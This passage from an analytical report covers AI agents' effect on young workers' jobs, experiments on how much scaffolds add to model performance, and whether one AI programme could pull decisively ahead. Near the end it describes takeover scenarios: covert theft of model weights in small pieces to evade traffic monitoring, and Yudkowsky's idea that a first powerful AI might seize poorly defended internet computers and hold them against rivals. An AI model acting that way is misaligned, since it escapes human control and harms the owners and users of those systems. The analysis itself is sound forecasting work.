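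### Young workers' jobs

Evidence from the wider economy is much weaker. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Hiring of young people in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

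Both findings could be right. Firms in the two countries may have adopted AI at different speeds, and AI could reduce hiring in a few occupations without clearly changing the national total. Suppose young workers in the most exposed jobs make up 3% of a workforce. Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, that would be only about 0.6% of all jobs. This would matter a great deal to the people looking for those jobs, but it is nowhere near a transformation of the economy.

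The employment gap also doesn't show whether tools or agents are responsible. A firm might hire fewer juniors because it has reorganised its work around a chatbot that helps its senior staff get more done, or because it has begun to fill junior posts with agents like Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker.

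## How much of an agent's performance comes from its scaffold

Whether a small team could build a transformative agent on a rented model depends on how much a scaffold can add. Herd expected it to add a great deal, while people who think training matters more expect it to add less to each new model. Experiments on this question seem to contradict one another, largely because each team chose to compare different things. In one experiment the scaffold explained 1.5% of the variation in success, and in another a new scaffold nearly doubled a model's score.

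### Why there may be no single share

To separate the two contributions, researchers need at least two models and two scaffolds, and they have to test all four combinations. Suppose the success rates come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Simple loop | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 30% |
| Newer model | 40% | 70% |

The newer model and the elaborate scaffold together add 50 points. If a company changes the model first, the model adds 20 points and the scaffold then adds 30, so the scaffold seems to account for 60% of the gain. If it changes the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 10 points and the model then adds 40, so the scaffold accounts for only 20%.

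The two answers differ because the scaffold adds 10 points to the older model's score and 30 to the newer one's. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, and here it is 30 − 10 = 20 points. Those 20 points appear only when both the model and the scaffold are changed. One convention averages the scaffold's gain over the two orders in which the changes can be made. This gives the scaffold 20 of the 50 points, or 40%, but it is only a rule for splitting the credit. The scaffold's share has a definite value only if the scaffold adds the same number of points to both models' scores.

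*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports a more extreme case on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team's own scaffold, and almost 10 points less in Claude Code. The newer Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code. Compared with Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, changing only the model lowers the score by 9 points, changing only the scaffold lowers it by almost 10, and changing both raises it by 27. Because each change lowers the score on its own, no percentage can sensibly describe the scaffold's share of the 27-point gain.

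The team's two possible explanations were that Anthropic had tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. The second explanation would fit Brown's remark that old scaffolds often made reasoning models worse.

### From 1.5% to 28 points

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) found the smallest scaffold effect, in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran three models in two scaffolds more than 25,000 times, on tasks from eight scientific fields. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required investigation, such as choosing which reagents to add to a solution to identify its ions. A model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that their analysis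 explained. The field and breadth of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

But the two scaffolds were very similar. Both ran the model in a simple loop without a separate planner or critic, and they differed mainly in how the model expressed its tool calls. The models differed much more, and included GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

The share of variation in performance attributed to the scaffold depends heavily on which models and scaffolds researchers compare. Suppose two models differ by 40 points and two scaffolds by 4, with no interaction. Variance grows with the square of a difference, so the choice of model accounts for 99% of it (1,600 parts against 16). If the models differed by only 4 points, the choice of scaffold would account for 50%, though it would still change the score by the same 4 points.

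Another of the team's experiments is better evidence that scaffolds have limits. The researchers gave agents either the first one or two steps of an earlier successful run or almost the whole run, which is more help than most scaffolds could provide. One or two correct steps were enough to raise the success rate when the task was to build a program that predicts the properties of materials. When the task was to identify ions, or to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, agents improved only if they received almost the whole solution. The researchers also found that in 68% of the runs they analysed, agents ignored evidence they had gathered, and concluded that better scaffolds alone cannot fix this. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because they did not test a scaffold with a critic that checks whether the agent has used its evidence.

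*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared scaffolds that differed more from one another. It ran five models three times on each of 139 questions from GAIA, the test on which AutoGPT had done badly. The first scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out. The third divided the task between a planner, an actor and a rater that could send an answer back for more work.

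The largest gap was 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the three-role scaffold. The 84% excludes runs that a software fault stopped. If those runs count as failures, the score falls to 70% and the gap to 14 points.

ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, with a web browser instead of a search tool and a text editor. Those two scaffolds worked in quite different ways, but Opus scored 84% in one and 82% in the other, which suggests that the tools explain much of the 28-point gap. Tools are part of a scaffold, so this is still a scaffold effect, but a search tool is easy to copy and has little to do with the planning and self-criticism that Herd had in mind.

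METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found no clear benefit from commercial scaffolds. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's own Triframe. Before each action, Triframe has copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them, then carries out the best one. To see whether luck could explain the differences, METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

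These tests may be a little unfair to the commercial products, whose makers expect a person to check in occasionally. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering further help, even though the tests had no user. But METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier tests with other models.

Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent on one set of tasks, but on another set Claude Code only tied with ReAct, a simple loop. The tasks were different, but a likely explanation is that CORE-Agent was holding the model back and ReAct was not. A large gap between two scaffolds can mean that one is very good or that the other is very bad. Most of the dispute about agents is over whether a scaffold can be very good, so a plain loop is the best baseline.

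### Five scaffolds and the role of luck

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, argued that people underestimate how much the scaffold limits a model. They compared five leading open-source scaffolds, all running GPT-4o, on 300 real problems from software projects. Together the scaffolds solved 184 problems, but the best one solved only 147, and only 52 were solved by all five. They inferred that GPT-4o could solve at least 37 problems that the best scaffold had left unsolved.

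However, they don't mention running any scaffold several times, and a single scaffold would also solve somewhat different problems on each run. Suppose five identical scaffolds always solve the same 49 problems and have an even chance of solving each of another 139. Together they would solve about 184, because at least one would succeed on 31 of every 32 uncertain problems. The number solved by all five would be about 53. Identical scaffolds would therefore produce almost exactly the real totals.

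Luck is a less likely explanation for the best scaffold's lead. In this example, each scaffold would solve about 118 problems, and chance would rarely change that total by more than 12. The real totals were 147 for the best scaffold and between 102 and 119 for the others. The best scaffold therefore probably was better, by at least 28 problems out of 300, or about 9 percentage points. The effect is smaller than it seems from the 37 missed problems, since running the best scaffold again might have solved many of them.

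### Do better models need scaffolds less?

Starace had preregistered his experiment, which means that he published his predictions before collecting the data. He predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less to stronger models. On the easier questions he was right about the three Claude models. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, the weakest, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so the strongest model was the most sensitive. (All these figures leave out the runs that the software fault stopped.)

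This fits Rajasekaran's experience at Anthropic that the tasks where scaffolds help get harder as models improve. But the result depends on including ReAct, which had different tools. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, the gap on the harder questions was 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, which is the pattern Starace had predicted. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, partly to save money. The scaffolds therefore did some of the planning that these models normally do themselves, so they would probably help less in ordinary use than they did in the experiment.

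The answer can also depend on how researchers measure improvement. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules a player has to discover. The score reflects how many levels an agent completes and how efficiently it does so. One of his scaffolds was the same for every kind of task. Another, specialised for these games, organised the agent's records by level and attempt, made the agent keep a written account of how each game worked, and restarted lost games automatically.

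| Model and reasoning effort | General scaffold | Specialised scaffold | Points gained | Share of missing points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high | 50.5 | 71.1 | 20.7 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, very high | 70.8 | 92.2 | 21.4 | 73% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6 | 97.9 | 8.3 | 79% |

The specialised scaffold added the fewest points to the strongest combination, which had only about 10 points left to gain. But it gained that combination a larger share of its missing points than it did any other. A company that wanted a higher average score would care about the gain in points, and one that needed an agent to work unsupervised might care more about the share of missing points gained.

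At the same reasoning effort, the scaffold's advantage was almost the same for both models. This counts somewhat against the training view, which predicts a shrinking advantage for scaffolds that make decisions for the model. But the comparison covers only two models and 25 games, and testing a few more generations of models would give much better evidence.

### Who writes the scaffold

People wrote the scaffolds in all of these experiments, but models can write them too. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked various models to build a scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini, a small, cheap model. GPT-5.4-mini had to read stories and descriptions of people's actions and answer questions about what the characters know, want or believe. The builder could practise on 5% of the questions, and the researchers then tested its scaffold on the full set.

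GPT-5.4-mini scored 49% without a scaffold and 76% on average with one. The best scaffold raised its score to 91%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a scaffold, so most scaffolds improved on the small model's score more than switching to the larger model would have.

The quality of the scaffold depended mainly on which model built it. Scaffolds by GPT-5.5 brought the small model to 88% on average, while those by the weakest builder, Grok-0.1, brought it to 56%. The software the builder worked in made hardly any difference. Hao and colleagues found something similar. With scaffolds written by Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5-mini averaged 66% across 13 sets of tasks, against 60% with the best of three standard methods designed by people. When GPT-5-mini wrote its own scaffolds, they did not beat those methods in most fields.

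This makes it harder to divide credit between model and scaffold. A two-by-two comparison would credit the scaffold with all of the small model's improvement, although the scaffold was good because developers had trained another model well enough to write it. Better training can thus improve an agent in two ways, through the model that does the work and through the model that designs its scaffold. But some of the improvement did not require a stronger model to write the scaffold. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own scaffolds, its score rose from 49% to 68%, so it had abilities that it did not use when it answered the questions directly.

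The best scaffolds worked mostly by doing reasoning that the small model would otherwise have had to do. In one of the four sets of questions, many answers depended on whether a character had seen something change. Builders noticed this and wrote ordinary code to apply the rule, and GPT-5.5's scaffolds then got every question in that set right. The same code would not help with an unrelated task such as booking a flight. Sutton warned against this kind of built-in knowledge, but a model can now produce it quickly, so researchers may mind less when it becomes obsolete.

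The stronger model also gained less from this help. With the same five builders, the average improvement was 26 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 11 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 76%. On two of the four sets, the scaffolds made Gemini slightly worse. In these tests, a scaffold and a better model could partly substitute for each other, whereas on CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 did well only in the right scaffold.

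Rodionov also tested whether a gain on one kind of task carries over to others. He added an instruction for the agent to stop and report whenever it was unsure how to proceed. A simple program then told the agent to carry on but gave no advice. He had developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3, where it raised average scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points. It also helped in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, by up to 5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical tasks that agents do by typing commands, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.2.

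So far, the largest gains have come from scaffolds that fit one kind of task, and the gains that carry over to other tasks have been small. An agent that transformed the economy would have to do thousands of kinds of work, and people could not write a special scaffold for each. The agent could still benefit from special scaffolds if it wrote them itself, but that ability would come largely from its training.

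### Better procedure or more computation

A scaffold can help by organising the work better or by making the model do more of it. Suppose an agent solves a problem in 20% of its attempts and a computer can recognise a correct solution. A scaffold that makes ten independent attempts will succeed about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but it will use ten times as much inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. To find out whether a more sophisticated scaffold organises the work better, researchers should compare it with a simple one that uses the same amount of inference.

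Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure such gains in a common unit. They reviewed five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating data. For each, they estimated a "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which developers would have to increase training computation to get the same benefit without the improvement. For example, if a scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and reaching 50% without the scaffold would take five times as much training computation, the gain is five.

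According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, some improvements were worth 5 to 20 times more training computation and cost less than 1% as much as training. That comparison leaves out the cost of running the model, and Epoch AI also noted that a few of the improvements made the model up to about 100 times more expensive to run. Such a method could be worth the price for someone with one important question but far too expensive for a company with a million customers.

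A scaffold's compute-equivalent gain also depends on the task. Suppose scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a tenfold increase adds 20 points on one test and 5 on another. A scaffold that adds 5 points on both tests has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.8 on the first and 10 on the second. If a task requires a web browser, no amount of training will let a model without one succeed, so a scaffold that provides one has an infinite gain. The later paper *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* relied on an "average task", which it describes as ill-defined.

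Rodionov's results allow a more direct comparison, because he recorded how much inference each agent used, in units weighted roughly by price. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort scored 28 in the general scaffold and used 9 units. The specialised scaffold raised its score to 53 but used 64 units. Increasing its reasoning effort by one level in the general scaffold raised its score to 50 and used 16 units. The reasoning that developers had trained into the model therefore achieved nearly as much as the specialised scaffold with a quarter as much inference.

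However, a better procedure sometimes improves performance with almost no extra inference. With GPT-5.6-sol at very high effort, the instruction to stop and report added 6.5 points and used less than 2% more inference. Rodionov cautioned that his experiments could not separate better use of information from extra or differently timed inference, but extra inference is very unlikely to explain the whole gain in this case.

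In Starace's experiment, more work often went with worse results. On the harder questions, ReAct agents averaged 22 tool calls, compared with 9 in the scaffold with three roles and 6 in the one that planned first. ReAct also produced the most text. The tools may again be responsible, since finding a fact probably takes more steps with a browser than with a search tool. Extra inference helps only if an agent can use it productively. METR raised Claude Code's allowance from 8 million to 32 million tokens to check whether it had been running out, and the agent's time horizon barely changed.

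### Teams of agents

A team is one way to use a lot of inference, but dividing the work between more roles doesn't improve every model's score. Starace's planner, actor and rater form a very small team. The fairest comparison is with the scaffold that planned first, because it had the same tools. On the harder questions, the team added 26 points for Haiku and about one for Opus. It lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 11 points.

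Large teams have done much more impressive work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Thirty agents working without a break for 11 days would do 330 agent-days of work, which would take one agent about 11 months. Much of what the team's scaffold provided was therefore speed.

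Computer-checked mathematics suits a team of agents unusually well. Once the team has agreed on exactly what each part of the proof must establish, an agent can rely on another agent's result as soon as the computer accepts it. A team running a shop has no such check, so one agent's mistake about stock could spread to every agent that relied on it.

The proof makes it very likely that a good scaffold can shorten a large project, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from the model. Measuring that would take at least two more attempts, one by a single agent with the same total computation and one by the same team using an older model. If the older model could not prove the individual steps, adding more copies of it would help little.

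### A new scaffold or a new model

Some of these experiments tested successive models in the same two scaffolds, so we can compare the gain from changing the scaffold with the gain from waiting for the next model. The table below shows both gains in points, as ranges. The range for the newer model covers its gains in the two scaffolds, and the range for the second scaffold covers its gains with the two models.

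| Benchmark and models | Change of scaffold | Gain from newer model | Gain from second scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench, Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | CORE-Agent to Claude Code | 11 to 15 | 14 to 18 |
| CORE-Bench, Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | CORE-Agent to Claude Code | −9 to about 36 | about −10 to 36 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6-sol | General to specialised | 20 to 21 | 21 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6-sol | Instruction to stop and report | 1.5 to 2.8 | 0.9 to 2.2 |

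In most of these cases, the scaffold improved performance about as much as one new model did. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 71.1 in the specialised scaffold, and its successor scored 70.8 in the general scaffold. A developer with a good scaffold could therefore have reached the next model's performance early, though at almost four times the inference cost.

These cases probably make scaffolds look more important than they usually are, because researchers are more likely to write about a scaffold that made a difference. In METR's tests, Claude Code did not measurably improve Opus 4.5's performance. Rodionov also cites a comparison of five scaffolds and five models on six benchmarks. Among the commercial models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in results than the choice of scaffold did.

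Over several generations, better models have mattered far more than scaffolds. On GAIA, GPT-4 scored 24% in the FRIDAY scaffold. In Starace's experiment three years after GPT-4's release, GPT-5.5 scored 78% in ReAct, the simplest of his scaffolds. He left out GAIA's hardest questions, and GPT-5.5 may have seen some of the published answers in training, so the true improvement is smaller than 54 points. But these two problems seem unlikely to account for most of the difference.

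Over three years on GAIA, a new model in a bare loop easily beat an older one in an elaborate scaffold, which counts against Herd's view. Over a single generation the two can perform equally well, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. A small team with a good scaffold might therefore lead on some kind of task until the next model arrives, but it would then have to show that its scaffold still helped. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* points out that the company that owns the model has an advantage because it can train each new model to work with its own scaffold.

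## Whether one programme will be clearly ahead

Owning a model gives a large programme an advantage over small teams that rent one, but not over other large programmes. Whether one large programme will get clearly ahead of the others depends on how quickly a lead grows and how quickly rivals can copy the leader. People were arguing about both questions long before language models existed.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

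In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson asked readers of his blog to imagine UberTool, a company that makes tools for improving tools and uses each improvement to produce the next. It would keep nearly all its inventions to itself until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI might do something similar. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In current terms, Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, in which one project far outpaces the rest of the world, and Hanson expected a distributed one.

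Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

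Yudkowsky thought AI differed from inventions like the computer mouse in how directly a competitor's output improves the competitor. A better mouse did little for the minds of the people designing the next one, whereas an AI that improves AI is improving the researcher. He compared this to reinvesting the payments from a bond. He cited the human brain as a precedent for a local takeoff.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what would decide the matter. Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, and Yudkowsky accepted them all and added more. Gaps widen when past wins help a competitor to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They narrow when information leaks and when competitors share standards. Hanson thought the transitions to farming and industry had produced less lopsided victories than earlier transitions mainly because people could copy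 the new practices. He expected any jump in growth from AI to be worldwide unless the barriers to copying AI were more like those between humans and chimpanzees.

### From Magma to OpenBrain

Later scenarios based on the local view involve a company training a language model. In Cotra's scenario, a company called Magma trains the decisive model alone, but only because she left out its competitors for simplicity. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, includes competitors. Its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of other companies, and the best Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind it.

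Money accounts for part of OpenBrain's lead. OpenBrain builds data centres that can train a model with a thousand times as much computation as GPT-4, and later pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. Such costs keep the number of competitors low, and Hanson noted that the leader tends to be further ahead of the runner-up when there are few competitors. Suppose the programmes are scattered at random over a range of twelve months of progress. The leader will be one month ahead on average if there are eleven programmes, and three months ahead if there are three. High costs therefore make a large gap more likely, but such a gap is just luck, and the next round of models could reverse it.

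Secrecy could make the lead more durable. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps its model Agent-2 for its own research, so rivals can't rent it or learn from its output. The previous model, Agent-1, let OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could have without AI, and Agent-2 triples the pace. About half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power, so tripling only the algorithmic half doubles the total, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

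Customers might also help a leader stay ahead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies that keep their weights private could train models directly on user feedback. A company with more users would get more feedback, build a better model and attract still more users. This is Hanson's case of past wins helping a competitor win again. However, several companies already have enough users to try training models this way.

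### How a three-month lead grows

Suppose, for illustration, that two programmes each make one step of progress a month, and one is three months ahead. The leader then begins to use AI in its research and speeds up to two steps a month. If the follower stays at one, the gap grows from three steps to nine after six months and 15 after a year. If the follower also speeds up, to 1.5 steps a month, the gap after a year is nine steps.

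| Follower's steps per month | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Calendar lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 steps | 15 steps | 7.5 months |
| 1.5 | 6 steps | 9 steps | 4.5 months |
| 2 | 3 steps | 3 steps | 1.5 months |

The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. In the first row, the follower has reached step 12 after a year. The leader started at step three and passed step 12 after four and a half months, so the calendar lag is seven and a half months. But the follower would need 15 months at its own speed to reach the leader's present position. Most published comparisons of models measure the calendar lag, which can make a fast-growing lead look fairly small.

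The first row also assumes that the follower stays slow for a whole year. If the leader sped up because its models became good enough to help with research, the follower's models should reach that point three months later. The gap would then stop growing at six steps, and the calendar lag would stay at three months.

If every programme follows the same path, the leader stays the same number of months ahead, but that lead represents more progress as the pace rises. If the pace rises from one step a month to ten, a three-month lead goes from three steps to 30, which would have taken two and a half years at the old pace. For the lead in months to grow, the leader needs an advantage that the follower won't get by reaching the same level, such as far more chips.

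The leader's speed in this example is realistic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's rough estimate that Anthropic is progressing at twice its historical rate. But a lead would grow as in the first row only if rivals had not also sped up, and this estimate covers only Anthropic.

### What theft and shared methods do to the lead

Suppose the slow follower steals the leader's newest model after a year. The gap immediately falls from 15 steps to zero, or to four if the stolen copy is two months old, because the leader has taken four steps since then. The follower still needs chips to use the model. If a chip shortage holds it to 1.5 steps a month, the leader pulls away again by half a step a month, and needs six months to rebuild a three-step lead from zero.

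In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the AI model Agent-2 with the help of an insider. They copy its weights, about 2.5 terabytes, in 25 pieces from 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid an obvious surge in traffic. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company soon trained an AI able to replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and might get the weights. The recipe may be more useful in the long run, because it would also help China train the next model.

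Most copying is slower and legal. Suppose the follower learns enough from papers and new staff to close a tenth of the gap each month, while the leader's greater speed adds one step a month. The gap then settles at ten steps, where the two effects are equal. If the follower can close a third of the gap each month, the gap settles at three steps, and the original lead never grows. In general, the gap settles at the difference in speed divided by the share of the gap that the follower closes each month.

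Nobody has measured precisely how much of AI developers' progress comes from each other's work, but the history suggests that the share is large. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. OpenAI kept the details of its first reasoning model secret, but DeepSeek released the weights of its own, R1, within months. However, Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that competitors share less when they care mainly about being first to a single large prize. If companies come to see AI research that way, they will publish less and guard their methods more closely, and past rates of copying will be a poor guide to future ones.

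### Three companies, three rankings

As of late 2026, no company has stayed clearly ahead for long. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines many tests into one Intelligence Index. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* described a near tie in January, with OpenAI one point ahead of Anthropic and two ahead of Google. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder set of tests in October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google overtook it the next day, though with a model available only to selected users.

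Anthropic was first again within three weeks, with a new model that scored 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI gained five points on 17 November and moved up to second place (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later Google released its fourth model in seven weeks and came third (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The table shows each company's best score. The January scores can't be compared with the rest because they come from older tests.

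| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| January (older tests) | 49 | 50 | 48 |
| 27 October | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| 28 October | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| 18 November | 65 | about 62 | 61 |

The order also depends on who does the testing. In the week to 15 November, Google had the top two models on Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, though the two were within the margin of error of each other (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI first on 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law. Each of the three companies therefore led at least one ranking in November. Even on the one day Claude Opus 5.5 led the new Intelligence Index, it came first on only three of the nine tests, and five other models led the other six.

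Anthropic's four-point lead over Google in November is small, and some of it may come from spending more on each task. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task at its highest setting, while Google's model cost $6.44. Companies can raise a model's score considerably by letting it work for longer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much.

These rankings cover only models that companies have released or shown to testers, so differences in release schedules can distort them. If two programmes are level, but one releases each model a month after finishing it and the other waits four months, the second will seem three months behind. With the same delays, the second programme would have to be three months ahead to seem level.

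Gaps in public scores can be misleading, as Google's 2026 releases show. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the index by four points early in the year, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Google then released no large proprietary model for more than seven months, and by the end of September its old model was 23 points behind OpenAI's best. Google closed the whole gap with one release, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It had presumably been making progress all along, so for much of that time the public scores made it look further behind than it was.

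A hidden lead is therefore possible, and the evidence against a clear leader is stronger for released models than for internal ones. But a company hiding a six-month lead would have to keep selling models much weaker than its best while rivals took its customers. It might accept losing customers if it needed all its chips for research, as OpenBrain does. Frequent releases suggest that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still expect to gain more from selling their models than from holding them back.

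### How far open-weight models trail

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify the models. This limits how far a well-funded programme can fall behind, because it could start from the best open-weight model instead of its own.

For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score to when its weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed and nobody had released anything better. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek's R1 had been 130 days behind at its release.

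Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, using its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of tests and found a lag of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train models on public tests or very similar material, so the private results are probably a better guide to ability.

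Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores are further evidence of this. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model came second on the older version of the Intelligence Index with 55 points, three behind Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later Artificial Analysis introduced a new version, in which most of the tests are private or have hidden answers. Kimi scored 46 on it, which was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the new tests were also harder, so secrecy may not explain the whole drop. Kimi still had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench, one of the nine tests.

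If the true lag is between two and ten months, a follower willing to switch to an open-weight model could lose less ground than in the earlier example. After a year at half the leader's speed, it would be seven and a half calendar months behind. Switching to an open-weight model four months behind the frontier would move it forward by three and a half months. This option lasts only as long as companies near the front keep publishing weights, and they have less reason to do so as the models become more valuable.

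### Merging the programmes

A government could create a clear leader by merging the existing programmes. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. A single Western project would have no Western rival, but its effect on the lead over China is much less clear, according to *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, December 2024).

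Merging the American programmes would pool all their chips, which should speed up their work. But a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas, and China might respond with a merger of its own. The merger would increase the American lead only if the United States gained more speed than China did. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the United States is six months ahead and a merger makes it 20% faster while China does nothing. After a year, the lead grows to 6 + 2.4 = 8.4 months of progress at the old rate. If China also merges its programmes and gains 20%, the lead stays at six months. If China gains 20% but bureaucracy slows the American project by 10%, the lead shrinks to 2.4 months.

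*AI 2027* also features mergers, and China moves first. Its government gathers the best researchers under DeepCent and gives them almost half the country's AI computing power. China has about 12% of the world's total in the scenario, so the merged project has only about 6%. American officials discuss nationalising OpenBrain after they learn what Agent-2 can do. The president's advisers warn him that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for stricter security.

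A single project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and more government help in protecting them, but it would also be a more valuable target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought was unsure which effect would be larger.

Forethought tentatively concluded that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. With several companies, outsiders can buy advanced AI from whichever treats them best, and each company has experts who could expose another's misconduct. A single project could adopt rules to the same effect, but its leaders could drop them later. Forethought was more confident that nobody should be sure a merger would be good. The near tie of late 2026 weakens the argument that companies should merge to share methods. Companies that are almost level probably have few important methods to teach one another, so the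 main gain would be pooled chips.

### How large a lead would have to be

Some programme will be first, even if only by a few weeks. Under Cotra's definition, which requires tenfold economic growth, a lead of weeks would hardly matter. Several companies would be selling similar agents long before the economy had grown that fast, and historians might disagree about which agent caused the growth. To be clearly ahead, a programme would have to do something important with its lead before the others caught up.

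Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a range of possible outcomes. Competitors might soon catch up with the first project to build AGI, while AGI changed the world slowly. Or, if AI progress became explosive enough, the first project might become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it.

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the pace of progress. At twice the old rate, a three-month lead would equal six months of progress at the old rate, which would win a company many customers but give it little control over its rivals. At 40 times the old rate, the same lead would equal ten years of progress. That might be enough to invent weapons or defences that nobody else could match. But factories and physical tests would speed up less than research, so the follower might catch up before the leader had built anything decisive.

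Such a pace could not last, because researchers eventually run out of easy improvements. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a field that would reach its limits after five to ten years of ordinary research. With AI that made research 100 times faster, it would reach them in about 18 to 37 days. A rival three months behind would reach the same limits roughly three months after the leader. Until the rival caught up, the leader would have an enormous advantage.

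Yudkowsky suggested that the first powerful AI might make such an advantage permanent by taking over all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defending them against any later AI. A follower that reached the same level of ability three months later could have no computers left to run on.

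## How fast agents are improving

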